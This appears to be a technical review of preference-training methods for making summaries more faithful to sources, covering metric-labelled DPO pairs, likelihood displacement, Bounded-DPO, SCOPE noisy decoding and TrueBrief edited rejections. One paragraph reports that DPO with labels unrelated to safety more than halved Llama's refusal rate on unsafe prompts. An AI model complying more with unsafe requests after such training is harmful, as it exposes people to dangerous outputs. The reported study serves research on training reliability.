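Across both datasets and both pair types, 13 of the 32 models trained with one metric ended up less faithful than they started. All 16 trained with both metrics and no filter improved, though some by only 0.1 points.

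The filter helped less consistently than Ye and colleagues suggest. It raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 settings, by as much as 8.1 points for BART on BBC articles, but on Reddit posts it lowered the score for BART and GPT-J with both pair types. Without the filter, a pair on which the metrics disagree apparently enters the training data twice, once in each order. The two updates cancel exactly at the start of training. If the model later favours one of the summaries, the two copies together pull it back slightly rather than simply adding noise.

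The two metrics disagreed on 27.3% to 37.3% of 1,000 generated pairs, depending on the model and dataset. For BART on BBC articles, they disagreed on 28.6%. If the two metrics were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, that rate would mean each was right on 83% of pairs and 96% of the labels that survived the filter were right. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is right. For example, if each metric were right on only 70% of pairs and they still disagreed on 28.6%, only 78% of the surviving labels would be right.

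### The same pairs with different labels

Choi and colleagues attribute GPT-J's collapse to the similarity of the two summaries, while Ye and colleagues attribute it to wrong labels. The results for BART on BBC articles help distinguish these explanations. BART's AlignScore was 61.9 before training.

| Pair | Average similarity | Beam search always chosen | Metric labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two beam search summaries | 0.94 | 62.0 | 86.6 |
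| Beam search and greedy | 0.83 | 36.3 | 86.1 |
| Beam search and random sample | 0.35 | 66.4 | 72.0 |

With beam search and greedy summaries, changing the labels made a difference of almost 50 points. Most of this came from the labels, since BART reached 79.9 with the metrics' labels even without the filter. Similar summaries therefore don't cause a collapse on their own, and with good labels they worked much better than pairs with a random sample.

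The comparison in the last row is less informative. The 66.4 comes from the earlier experiment by Choi and colleagues, so the training runs may have differed in other ways. The metrics would also have marked the beam search summary as chosen in most of these pairs, because random samples had an average AlignScore of only 19.2.

Wrong labels don't explain everything either. BART's top beam search summaries scored 61.9 on average, the second ones 61.5 and the greedy ones 58.9. Always choosing the top one should therefore be right about half the time against the second summary and somewhat more often against the greedy one. Yet the model collapsed with greedy summaries as the rejected responses and hardly changed with the second ones. Wrong labels also did little harm with very different texts, as when Choi and colleagues trained GPT-J to prefer gibberish over its beam search summaries.

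The damage also varies between models. When the beam search summary was always the chosen response and the better of the two near-identical pair types was used, AlignScore rose in four of the eight settings and fell in the other four. It rose from 89.6 to 92.3 for GPT-J on Reddit posts, the combination that had collapsed for Choi and colleagues. Either GPT-J can be trained on pairs of beam search summaries without collapsing, or the collapse with greedy summaries did not recur.

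### How both summaries can become less likely

A second explanation for the collapse is likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one. Pal and colleagues (2024) linked this to pairs that differ by only a few words. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) worked out how the probability of each word changes.

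Suppose the chosen summary is "Millbrook council voted to close the library in March" and the rejected one has "reopen" instead of "close". The words before "close" and "reopen" are the same in both summaries, so the upward and downward updates to their probabilities cancel. Training then makes "close" more likely and "reopen" less likely at that point in the summary.

The words after it, "the library in March", are the same in both summaries but follow different contexts. DPO pushes their probability up after "close" and down after "reopen". The contexts are so similar that training can hardly change one probability without the other, so both move in the direction of the stronger push. For a word with probability p, the push on its logit is proportional to 1 − p. If the model gives each of these words a probability of 0.9 after "close" and 0.7 after "reopen", the downward push is three times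 as strong as the upward one (0.3 against 0.1), so the words become less likely in both summaries.

The next table adds up the effects on log-probability, in units of the step size. It assumes that "close" starts with probability 0.9 and "reopen" with 0.05, that each later word has one alternative, and that an update in one of the two later contexts applies equally to the other.

| Part of the summary | Change for chosen | Change for rejected |
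|---|---|---|
| "Millbrook council voted to" | 0 | 0 |
| "close" or "reopen" | +0.15 | −1.85 |
| "the library in March" | −0.16 | −0.48 |
| Total | −0.01 | −2.33 |

The chosen summary becomes slightly less likely, but the rejected one falls much further, so the DPO loss still improves. "Close" can't gain much because its probability was already 0.9. If it had started at 0.5, its log-probability would have risen by 0.55, and the chosen summary would have become more likely overall. Beam search summaries are especially prone to this effect because they consist largely of words to which the model already assigns high probability. A longer shared ending also makes the chosen summary's probability fall further.

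Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the whole response was "Positive" or "Negative", the correct response became more likely. When both responses continued with "sentiment", the correct response became less likely, and adding "based on my judgement" reduced its likelihood further.

For whole responses, the earlier formula for the effect of one training step gives

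```
change in log π(y_w|x) ≈ C · ( g_w·g_w − g_w·g_l )
change in log π(y_l|x) ≈ C · ( g_w·g_l − g_l·g_l )
```

where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-probabilities and C is a positive number. If g_w·g_w is 4, g_l·g_l is 9 and g_w·g_l is 5, the chosen response changes by −C and the rejected one by −4C. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected gradient was often the larger of the two, which is the condition under which both responses can fall.

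Word overlap is a poor guide to which pairs will lower the chosen response's probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* adds up the model's internal vectors over each response, giving H_w for the chosen response and H_l for the rejected one, and calculates the score H_w·H_l − H_w·H_w. This has the same form as the condition for the chosen response's probability to fall, with internal vectors in place of gradients. In tests on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, groups with higher scores always had larger falls in the chosen responses' probability. The number of word edits between the responses did not predict the falls.

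High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one, which may explain BART's collapse. Beam search by total log-probability favours short texts. If BART's greedy summaries were usually longer, always rejecting them would have produced many pairs of the most harmful kind. The top two beam search summaries are probably closer in length, and metric labels would sometimes make the longer one the chosen response. The paper reports neither the lengths nor the log-probabilities needed to confirm this.

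The two explanations may also work together. When good metrics supply the labels, the chosen and rejected summaries differ mostly in how well the source supports them, so any probability the chosen summary loses can move to other faithful summaries. When the labels have little to do with faithfulness, that probability can move to any other output, faithful or not. BART's accuracy at telling chosen from rejected summaries stayed flat during training with the beam search summary always chosen, so it was not learning a usable distinction. Pairs the model hasn't learned to rank also keep a large weight in the DPO gradient.

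The refusal experiment in *Unintentional Unalignment* is a close parallel. For more than 70% of the unsafe prompts, both of the model's responses were refusals, and a reward model decided which was chosen. The labels on these pairs therefore didn't distinguish refusing from complying, and Llama's refusal rate fell by more than half after training. Picking the chosen refusal at random had a similar effect.

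### Limiting the gain from the rejected response

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, changed the loss so that the model can't improve it indefinitely by making the rejected response less likely. In their method, Bounded-DPO, a mixture of the trained model and the reference model replaces the trained model's probability for the rejected response:

```
loss  = −log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_mix(y_l|x) ) − β · log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )
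π_mix = λ · π + (1 − λ) · π_ref
```

Suppose the chosen response starts at a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one at 0.1, a ratio of 4. If training lowers them to 0.1 and 0.001, the ratio rises to 100, which is a large improvement under ordinary DPO. With λ = 0.5, the mixture for the rejected response is about 0.05, so the ratio falls to 2 and the same change is a deterioration under Bounded-DPO.

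The mixture is always at least (1 − λ) times the rejected response's original probability. The chosen response must therefore keep at least (1 − λ) of its own original probability, or half when λ = 0.5, for the loss to stay at or below its starting value. This guarantee applies to training on a single pair. With many pairs, the total loss can fall while one chosen response loses more than half its probability.

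Two earlier remedies do not change the rejected term. DPOP, from Pal and colleagues, adds a penalty whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. Another method adds an SFT loss on the chosen response. Cho and colleagues note that with common settings the SFT term pushes up the likelihood of the chosen response at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, and in their training runs it moved the model far from the reference model.

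| Loss | IFEval, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with SFT loss | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO came first in all three tests, but each result is from one run, and its lead over DPO on IFEval, which has 541 prompts, is less than two points. The models were also trained on existing response pairs rather than their own samples. A beam search summary is already among the model's most likely outputs, so making it even more likely may not help much.

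A direct test of the two explanations would be to train BART with Bounded-DPO on its beam search and greedy summaries, with the beam search summary always chosen. If the collapse disappeared, falling probabilities would be the likely cause. BART would still be unlikely to become more faithful, because changing the loss does not correct the labels.

### The cost in overall quality

Ye and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini to compare summaries of 500 texts from each dataset. The table shows how often it preferred those from the model trained with metric labels. The last column compares that model with a version trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, which wasn't available for the reasoning model.

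| Model | BBC: against starting model | Reddit: against starting model | Reddit: against human-preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 51.4% | 47.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-J | 44.2% | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 42.0% | 43.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 39.0% | 40.8% | – |

The standard error is about 2.2 points, so BART's results against its starting model and GPT-J's result on Reddit posts are consistent with a tie. The other five results show a real loss. On BBC articles, the reasoning model gained 0.7 AlignScore points but lost 61% of comparisons, which is a poor trade unless faithfulness matters far more than anything else.

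Ye and colleagues suggest that the starting models did better because SFT on human summaries had made them more fluent or informative. That can't explain the results for Llama and the reasoning model, which had no such training but lost by the widest margins. According to its explanations, the judge mostly preferred the starting models' summaries because they contained more detail. Leaving out details is an easy way to avoid errors, and neither training metric penalises it.

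The new summaries won 52.0% to 80.0% of comparisons with those from models trained on pairs in which the beam search output was always the chosen response. But those pairs were also near-identical, which makes them unsuitable for that rule. Choi and colleagues recommend pairing beam search output with random samples, and the result is little evidence of how the method compares with that approach.

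### Whether AlignScore shares errors with the training metrics

Ye and colleagues did not use AlignScore for labelling, so it tests the models better than SBERTScore or SummaC would. It is still closely related to both, because all three compare the summary with the source piece by piece, and AlignScore and SummaC both rely on models trained to judge whether one text supports another. Scores on FactCC also improved, but it is an entailment classifier too.

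A summary that copies a sentence from the source would score well on all these metrics. If training mainly taught the models to copy more, or to make fewer claims, every faithfulness score would rise. The general fall in ROUGE-L is consistent with this, though errors in the human summaries could also explain it. The paper doesn't measure copying, but Choi and colleagues had found that it increased over repeated rounds of their method.

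Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small classifier to predict human judgements of faithfulness from surface features such as word overlap, and used its confidence to sort summaries into easy, medium and hard. SummaC-Conv did much worse on the medium and hard summaries, which suggests that it relies on those features. Newer metrics also did poorly on the hard ones. Two nearly identical summaries have almost the same surface features, so the metrics are least reliable when comparing them.

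The best evidence of a real improvement comes from using ChatGPT to classify the factual errors in summaries from before and after training. It found many more error-free summaries after training, and fewer wrong names, numbers and relationships in most settings. ChatGPT is less likely to share the metrics' weaknesses because it is a general language model, but it would also find fewer errors in summaries that contain less information. Having people check a few hundred BART summaries, and measuring how much text the summaries copy, would show how much of the 24.7-point gain is real.

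### Combining two scores by a gate or a sum

Instead of requiring both metrics to agree, a developer could add the scores, or use one as a gate that a response must pass before the other ranks it. Suppose one summary scores 0.95 for faithfulness and 0.40 for coverage of the main points, and another scores 0.65 on both. Adding the scores would make the first summary the chosen response, by 1.35 to 1.30. With a gate that requires at least 0.5 for coverage, the second would be chosen. The agreement filter would drop the pair, because each summary wins on one score.

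*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) compares gates and sums in a task where a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model designs engines. A good design must be feasible and have a mass close to a target. The model wrote 16 designs for each of 1,000 sets of requirements. The four highest-ranked designs became the chosen responses, and the four lowest-ranked became the rejected ones. The gate ranked designs by mass score but put any that were probably infeasible at the bottom. The sums added the mass score to a weighted feasibility score. The last column shows how often the trained model's designs were both feasible and close to the target mass, averaged over three runs.

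| Ranking rule | Pairs shared with the gate | Feasibility gap | Mass gap | Designs meeting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 100% | 0.48 | 0.63 | 31.1% |
| Sum, weight 1 | 9.9% | 0.64 | 0.11 | 13.4% |
| Sum, weight 0.1 | 15.0% | 0.48 | 0.52 | 31.2% |
| Sum, weight 0.005 | 21.0% | 0.13 | 0.82 | 25.8% |

The gaps measure how much better the chosen designs were than the rejected ones on each requirement. With a weight of 1, the feasibility score dominated the sum, so the model learned little about mass from the pairs. With a weight of 0.1, the pairs had clear gaps on both requirements, and the trained model matched the one trained on the gate's pairs, even though the two sets had only 15% of their pairs in common. Different pairs can therefore lead to equally good models, provided the models learn the same things from them.

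The weight of 0.005 had worked best for picking a single design from a pool, but not for building training pairs, because pairs depend on which responses rank lowest as well as which rank highest.

The agreement filter needs no weights because it uses only the order of the two summaries on each metric. Multiplying one metric's scores by 100 would therefore not change the filter's labels. But it has no minimum standard, so it can keep a pair in which both summaries are unfaithful, as long as both metrics score the same one higher.

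The choice between a gate and a sum doesn't always matter. On GSM8K, Cieślak and Łubiński required a correct answer in a particular format. The pairs chosen by the two rules were of almost the same quality, and the trained models met both requirements 64.7% of the time with the sum and 64.2% with the gate.

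## Rejected texts with a controlled amount of invented content

Ye and colleagues used two metrics to identify the less faithful of two similar summaries. In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) instead create the unfaithful text on purpose. The chosen response is the dataset's human-written text, and the rejected response is an unfaithful text that the model writes for the same source. The method needs no scorer, and a single setting, α, controls how much of the rejected text the model writes without seeing the source.

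### Noisy decoding

SCOPE splits the training data in half. SFT on the first half turns a pre-trained model into one that can summarise articles or describe tables. For each source in the second half, the fine-tuned model and the original pre-trained model then write the rejected text together, one token at a time. With probability 1 − α, the next token comes from the fine-tuned model, which sees the source and the text so far. With probability α, it comes from the pre-trained model, which sees only the text so far. The probability of each possible next token is therefore

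```
p(next) = (1 − α) · p_fine-tuned(next | text so far, source)
          + α · p_pre-trained(next | text so far)
```

DPO then trains the fine-tuned model on the finished pairs, with β at 0.1.

One source table lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as the 76th governor of South Carolina. Suppose the text so far is "Daniel Henry Chamberlain was the". The fine-tuned model might give "76th" a probability of 0.9 and "first" 0.01, while the pre-trained model gives them 0.001 and 0.2. With α = 0.5, "76th" has a probability of about 0.45 and "first" about 0.1. If "first" is drawn, both models have to continue from it, so one invented word can lead to more. But the pre-trained model can also produce correct tokens. After "governor of South", it would probably write "Carolina" without seeing the table.

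Duong and colleagues print the texts they got for this table at different noise levels:

| α | Rejected text |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | Correct |
| 0.1 | Correct, but adds that he was the first governor elected by popular vote |
| 0.3 | "Daniel P. Chamberlain", elected in 1854 |
| 0.5 | The 7th governor, from December 1974, and a former member of Congress |
| 0.7 | "Danielle Hatcher Chamberlain", a senator and governor of Mississippi |
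| 0.8 | A discovery by a Japanese amateur astronomer |
| 0.9 | A string of Latin species names |

### Faithfulness gains

Duong and colleagues trained Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B on four datasets of tables and other structured data and three summarisation datasets. They compared SCOPE with SFT on all the data and with four other methods. Two of these, context-aware decoding and PMI decoding, make a token less likely if a model without the source would also predict it. Critic-driven decoding uses a classifier to steer the model towards supported tokens. CLIFF trains the model to distinguish correct texts from automatically corrupted ones.

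The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B. For structured data, the NLI score uses an entailment model to check both that the text contains every fact in the source and that the source supports the text. It takes the lowest of these probabilities, so leaving out facts lowers the score. Summaries are scored with AlignScore. The last column shows how often GPT-4 rated SCOPE's text more faithful than the SFT model's, and how often it rated it less faithful. The rest were ties.

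| Dataset | SFT | Best of the four other methods | SCOPE | GPT-4: SCOPE / SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo (Wikipedia tables) | 46.4 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 35% / 18% |
| E2E (restaurant data) | 92.6 | 92.7 | 94.6 | 11% / 4% |
| FeTaQA (questions about tables) | 39.1 | 39.7 | 43.0 | 30% / 25% |
| WebNLG (linked facts) | 79.4 | 79.9 | 83.4 | 30% / 14% |
| SAMSum (chat dialogues) | 80.7 | 81.7 | 83.7 | 58% / 33% |
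| BBC articles | 56.3 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 61% / 36% |
| PubMed (medical articles) | 46.9 | 52.7 | 58.2 | 75% / 3% |

Duong and colleagues report improvements of up to 14% over existing methods, though some of their results are better than that. On PubMed, Mistral with SCOPE reached an AlignScore of 55.4, 18% above the best alternative. But SCOPE lowered some scores. On the restaurant data, for example, it reduced the NLI score of the 13-billion-parameter Llama from 93.4 to 91.6.

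Human judges agreed with GPT-4. Five people each compared 25 pairs of descriptions of Wikipedia tables, with instructions to consider only faithfulness and to call a tie if both texts contained an error. They called 56 ties and preferred SCOPE in 50 cases and SFT in 19, a lead too large to attribute to chance.

SCOPE's summaries were usually less like the human ones, even though those were the chosen responses. On BBC articles, ROUGE-L fell from 34.9 to 27.6 for Llama 2 7B and from 36.3 to 24.6 for Mistral. DPO can push a model well past its chosen responses, as Geng and colleagues found with section headings. Here the human summaries were more faithful than the noisy ones, though many also contain unsupported content, and the model seems to have become even more faithful than the human summaries.

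Some of the gain comes from copying. Duong and colleagues note that SCOPE's summaries of BBC articles tend to quote the article directly. One of their examples begins 'Bristol City boss Lee Johnson "hurts" to be "ashamed"', which strings together words from the manager's interview. The summary isn't grammatical, but it has an AlignScore of 86.5, compared with 4.0 for a fluent SFT summary that adds a final match score the article doesn't support. In another example, the SFT summary names the wrong footballer. SCOPE gets the surname right but adds a first name, "Nicky", that isn't in the article. GPT-4 preferred the SCOPE version in both cases, but it was told to judge only faithfulness.

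The low starting score on BBC articles comes largely from SFT on the human summaries. When Duong and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on general instructions instead, its AlignScore on the same articles was 84.7, and SCOPE raised it only to 86.6. SCOPE recovered less than a third of the difference between the two SFT models when applied to the one trained on the summaries. Developers who don't need BBC-style summaries would do better to skip that SFT.

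### Training at low, medium and high noise

Duong and colleagues varied α and recorded the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected texts during training. They found three patterns, first on Wikipedia tables and then on chat dialogues. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B on the dialogues. SFT on all the dialogue data gave an AlignScore of 80.7 and a ROUGE-L of 45.2.

| Noise | Log-probabilities during training | AlignScore | ROUGE-L |
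|---|---|---|---|
| Low (α = 0.1) | Both texts become much less likely | Falls | Falls sharply, as the output becomes repetitive |
| Medium (α = 0.5) | The chosen text holds steady and the rejected one falls | Rises to 83.7 | Falls slightly, to 42.2 |
| High (α = 0.7) | The rejected text falls abruptly | Close to SFT | Close to SFT |

The best values of α were between 0.4 and 0.6. For the main results, Duong and colleagues searched only this range, and 0.5 worked best for 12 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset.

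They attribute the failure at low noise to rejected texts that are too close to what the model would write. With α = 0.1, a 12-token text has a 28% chance (0.9^12) of containing no token from the pre-trained model. Such a text is an ordinary sample from the fine-tuned model and may be as faithful as the human text. Pairs like this mostly teach the model about style.

That alone should not cause a collapse. If every rejected text were an ordinary sample from the starting model, the first DPO update would match SFT on the chosen texts, according to the proof by Pan and colleagues. But SCOPE generates the rejected texts only once, before DPO begins, so they stop being samples from the model as it changes, and the updates that lower their probability no longer cancel out. Training then keeps making the model's normal wording less likely. The human text shares much of that wording, so its probability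 falls too, as can happen with near-identical summaries.

With high noise, the pairs are too easy, as they are with temperature-5 samples. The model can separate the two texts by making words about Japanese astronomers less likely, but those words were already very unlikely in a description of a governor, so its output hardly changes. With medium noise, the rejected text contains errors that the model might make, such as "7th" for "76th".

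AlignScore is an unreliable measure of the noise level. For the rejected summaries of BBC articles, the score first fell as α rose and then increased slightly, even though the texts were becoming irrelevant. Duong and colleagues suspect that AlignScore gives completely irrelevant text a constant score above zero.

β also mattered. On BBC articles, raising it from 0.1 to 5 lowered AlignScore from 65.4 to 57.5 and raised ROUGE-L from 30.7 to 33.8. Both scores moved back towards those of SFT, much as they do with high noise. The loss function mattered less. On Wikipedia tables, the NLI score was 49.9 with DPO and 49.3 with ORPO, a preference loss that needs no reference model.

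### A better model for writing the errors

The best noise level also depends on the model that writes without the source. *RAC* (Kebir, Guigue and colleagues, 2026) adapted noisy decoding to a search assistant that asks users to clarify vague queries. A good question should offer only options that the retrieved passages cover. *RAC* trained Llama 3.1 8B with an equal mix of DPO and SFT loss and set α to 0.7, a value that was too high for SCOPE.

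They replaced the raw pre-trained model with one trained by SFT to write clarifying questions from the query alone. This model has learned the form of such questions but has no access to the passages. The next table compares the two choices on ClariQ, a set of search queries. PARENT recall measures how well the question covers names and phrases from the passages.

| Model that writes without the passages | AlignScore | PARENT recall | ROUGE-L |
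|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO (SFT only) | 51.3 | 53.2 | 36.3 |
| Raw pre-trained model | 50.8 | 50.7 | 33.8 |
| Model trained to write questions | 52.4 | 55.8 | 35.5 |

When the rejected texts came from the raw pre-trained model, DPO made the questions slightly less faithful than SFT alone. Kebir and colleagues explain that these texts often don't look like clarifying questions, so they are too easy to reject. With texts from the task-trained model, DPO improved faithfulness, but only by a small amount. On ClariQ, GPT-4 rated the DPO model's question more faithful in 28% of cases and the SFT model's in 23%, with the rest tied.

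### Rejected summaries made by editing

In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) make rejected summaries by editing the chosen ones. The language-processing tool spaCy finds the names, dates and numbers in a reference summary, and a language model replaces them with similar but false values. Llama 3.1 8B then rewrites some of the sentences and adds details that are not in the source. For the library item, the result might be "Milbury council voted 8–3 to close the town's library in May, after years of falling visitor numbers".

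The trained models are Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, so they wrote neither the chosen nor the rejected texts they learn from. The rejected text stays close to the chosen one in structure and style, which should stop the model from telling them apart by style alone.

*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) criticises synthetic errors of this kind because they miss the patterns of real model errors, which also differ between domains. It instead marks the errors in summaries that language models wrote. SCOPE comes closer to real errors because its false details come from the model's own predictions. It also beat CLIFF, which uses corrupted texts, but the two methods use different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the error type.

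Lakara and colleagues varied the amount of invented content for the 0.5-billion-parameter model. They measured faithfulness by having GPT-4o split each summary into separate statements and calculating the share of statements that the source supports.

| Edits in the rejected summaries | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| False names and numbers only | 0.71 |
| False names and numbers, few invented details | 0.77 |
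| False names and numbers, many invented details | 0.71 |
| False names and numbers, both levels of invented details | 0.74 |

A moderate amount of invented content worked best, as it did for SCOPE, but the evidence is weak because the 0.77 has a standard deviation of 0.04. The labels are also an uncertain guide to how much false content the texts contain, because Llama was prompted to rewrite sentences by keeping the original meaning and adding relevant details, with no instruction to add anything false.

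### One rejected summary or several

A developer who can produce unfaithful summaries on demand could use more than one for each chosen summary. Lakara and colleagues made three, with Llama rewriting one sentence, half of the sentences or all of them. They tried three ways of using them. One makes three separate pairs with the same chosen summary. Another puts a scaled sum of the three rejected log-ratios into the DPO loss. The last, based on the Plackett–Luce model of rankings, compares the chosen summary with all three at once:

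```
loss = −log( e^(β·h_w) / ( e^(β·h_w) + e^(β·h_1) + e^(β·h_2) + e^(β·h_3) ) )
```

h_w is the log-ratio of the chosen summary, and h_1 to h_3 are those of the rejected summaries. This is the ordinary DPO loss when there is only one rejected summary, but with three, it most strongly penalises the one with the highest log-ratio.

GPT-4o also rated completeness, relevance, fluency and coherence from 1 to 5:

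| Model | Rejected summaries | Faithfulness | Completeness | Relevance | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | One | 0.77 | 2.66 | 3.19 | 3.91 | 3.56 |
| 0.5B | Three, separate pairs | 0.74 | 2.69 | 3.21 | 3.85 | 3.52 |
| 0.5B | Three, summed | 0.74 | 2.54 | 3.12 | 3.83 | 3.47 |
| 0.5B | Three, compared at once | 0.73 | 2.54 | 3.13 | 3.85 | 3.50 |
| 3B | One | 0.93 | 3.43 | 4.09 | 4.71 | 4.48 |
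| 3B | Three, summed | 0.93 | 3.46 | 4.16 | 4.73 | 4.54 |
| 3B | Three, compared at once | 0.92 | 3.51 | 4.05 | 4.68 | 4.51 |

Lakara and colleagues conclude that "less is more", meaning that one rejected summary works better than three. The smallest model's faithfulness scores fit this conclusion, but the differences are no larger than the standard deviations. In the 3-billion-parameter model, summing three rejected summaries matched or beat using one on every score. The sets of three also always include heavily rewritten summaries, which did badly in the earlier test, so any disadvantage could come from the amount of invented content rather than the number of rejected summaries.

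### Whether faithfulness costs fluency

Choi and colleagues suspected that their faithful summaries were less fluent but never measured it, and Ye and colleagues asked only for an overall preference. The separate ratings in TrueBrief are more direct evidence:

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Completeness | Relevance | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | None | 0.72 | 2.57 | 3.18 | 3.92 | 3.60 |
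| 0.5B | SFT | 0.73 | 2.54 | 3.15 | 3.91 | 3.52 |
| 0.5B | DPO | 0.77 | 2.66 | 3.19 | 3.91 | 3.56 |
| 1.5B | None | 0.81 | 3.22 | 3.71 | 4.45 | 4.30 |
| 1.5B | SFT | 0.84 | 3.15 | 3.63 | 4.23 | 4.02 |
| 1.5B | DPO | 0.86 | 3.20 | 3.81 | 4.44 | 4.23 |
| 3B | None | 0.91 | 3.30 | 4.23 | 4.68 | 4.53 |
| 3B | SFT | 0.93 | 3.52 | 4.22 | 4.72 | 4.59 |
| 3B | DPO | 0.93 | 3.43 | 4.09 | 4.71 | 4.48 |
| 7B | None | 0.95 | 3.30 | 4.24 | 4.73 | 4.60 |
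| 7B | SFT | 0.96 | 3.79 | 4.38 | 4.83 | 4.72 |
| 7B | DPO | 0.96 | 3.80 | 4.39 | 4.85 | 4.73 |

DPO made the summaries of all four models more faithful without making them less fluent. Compared with the untrained models, fluency changed by −0.01, −0.01, +0.03 and +0.12 points from the smallest model to the largest. Completeness fell only for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, by 0.02 points, so the models did not become more faithful by leaving things out. SFT lowered that model's fluency by 0.22 points and DPO did not, but the ratings have standard deviations of about 0.2.

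The gains in faithfulness are small too, at one to five points out of 100. DPO did no better than SFT in the two larger models, which had little room to improve. A fuller version of the results in the same paper lists the smallest model at 0.74 before training and 0.75 after SFT, which would halve DPO's lead over SFT. Lakara and colleagues also used the faithfulness score to pick the best checkpoint from each run, though on separate validation data.

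How the pairs are built may explain why fluency held up. Llama writes well-formed sentences, so the chosen and rejected summaries are about equally fluent, and training on them should do little to change the model's fluency. In SCOPE, the rejected texts are often clumsy but the chosen ones are fluent, so training should favour fluency. The ungrammatical sentence about Bristol City shows that training doesn't always keep the output fluent. Copying is a more likely cause of that error than the rejected texts, because phrases copied from an article don't always fit together in one sentence.
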